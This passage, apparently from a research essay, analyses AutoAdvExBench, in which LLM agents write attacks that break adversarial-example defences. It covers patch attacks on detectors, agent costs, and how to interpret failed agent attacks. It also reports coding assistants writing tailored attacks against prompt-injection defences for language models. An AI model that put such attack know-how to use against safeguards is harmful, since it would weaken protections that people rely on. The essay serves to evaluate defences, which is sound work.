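All 75 defences protect image classifiers, and the attacks are faint changes spread over the whole image. The results therefore don't directly show how well agents could break patch defences for object detectors. An agent attacking such a defence would also have to make the patch work at different positions, sizes and angles, and the benchmark would need to score the patch by the detector's AP on photographs the agent hadn't used.

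A patch benchmark would also need a different definition of a break. The patch optimised against PBCAT's Faster R-CNN lowered the detector's AP by about 18 points. AutoAdvExBench's rule would count that attack as a failure, although such a loss could matter a great deal in a car. A patch benchmark would also need a control, such as a plain grey square.

A successful attack in AutoAdvExBench doesn't conclusively show that the original defence fails either. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings. Some of the defences also had published attacks that a model could have seen in training. The researchers doubted that this had inflated the scores, since success rates were low and supplying the attack paper didn't help. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but a stronger model might make better use of attacks from its training data.

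### What cheap adaptive attacks would change

Running the agent cost from $0.51 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $3.74 (o1) per defence. Running it on all 75 defences took between 24 and 56 hours on a computer with one GPU. At $0.51 each, trying all 51 research defences with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $26, or a little over $4 for each of the six it broke.

At that price, the designers of a defence could attack it themselves before publishing, and reviewers could repeat the test. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025) recommends this for defences that protect language models from malicious instructions hidden in text. Coding assistants read the code of three such defences and wrote tailored attacks, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

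A successful attack shows the designers that their defence can be broken, but a failed one may mean only that the agent couldn't run the code. Designers who report only that "an AI agent could not break our defence" make the same mistake as those who relied on AutoAttack alone. They should at least report how far the agent got. Failure at the first stage is not evidence of robustness, because the agent never tested the defence. If the agent obtained good gradients, tried several losses and still failed, that is some evidence, though a better attack may exist.

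Cheap code doesn't make every attack cheap to run. For slow defences such as PAD, computing time could easily cost more than the agent.

Attackers could use the same agents, and they need only one attack that works. Systems that use a published defence with public code would be the most exposed, because the agent can test its attack on an exact copy. Someone trying to evade a police camera or fool a car usually has no such copy. An agent could still optimise a pattern against public detectors, but the pattern would then have to work on a different system, and such transfer mostly failed in Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars. The attacker would also have to print the pattern and test it in front of a real camera, which a language model can't do with only a code repository.
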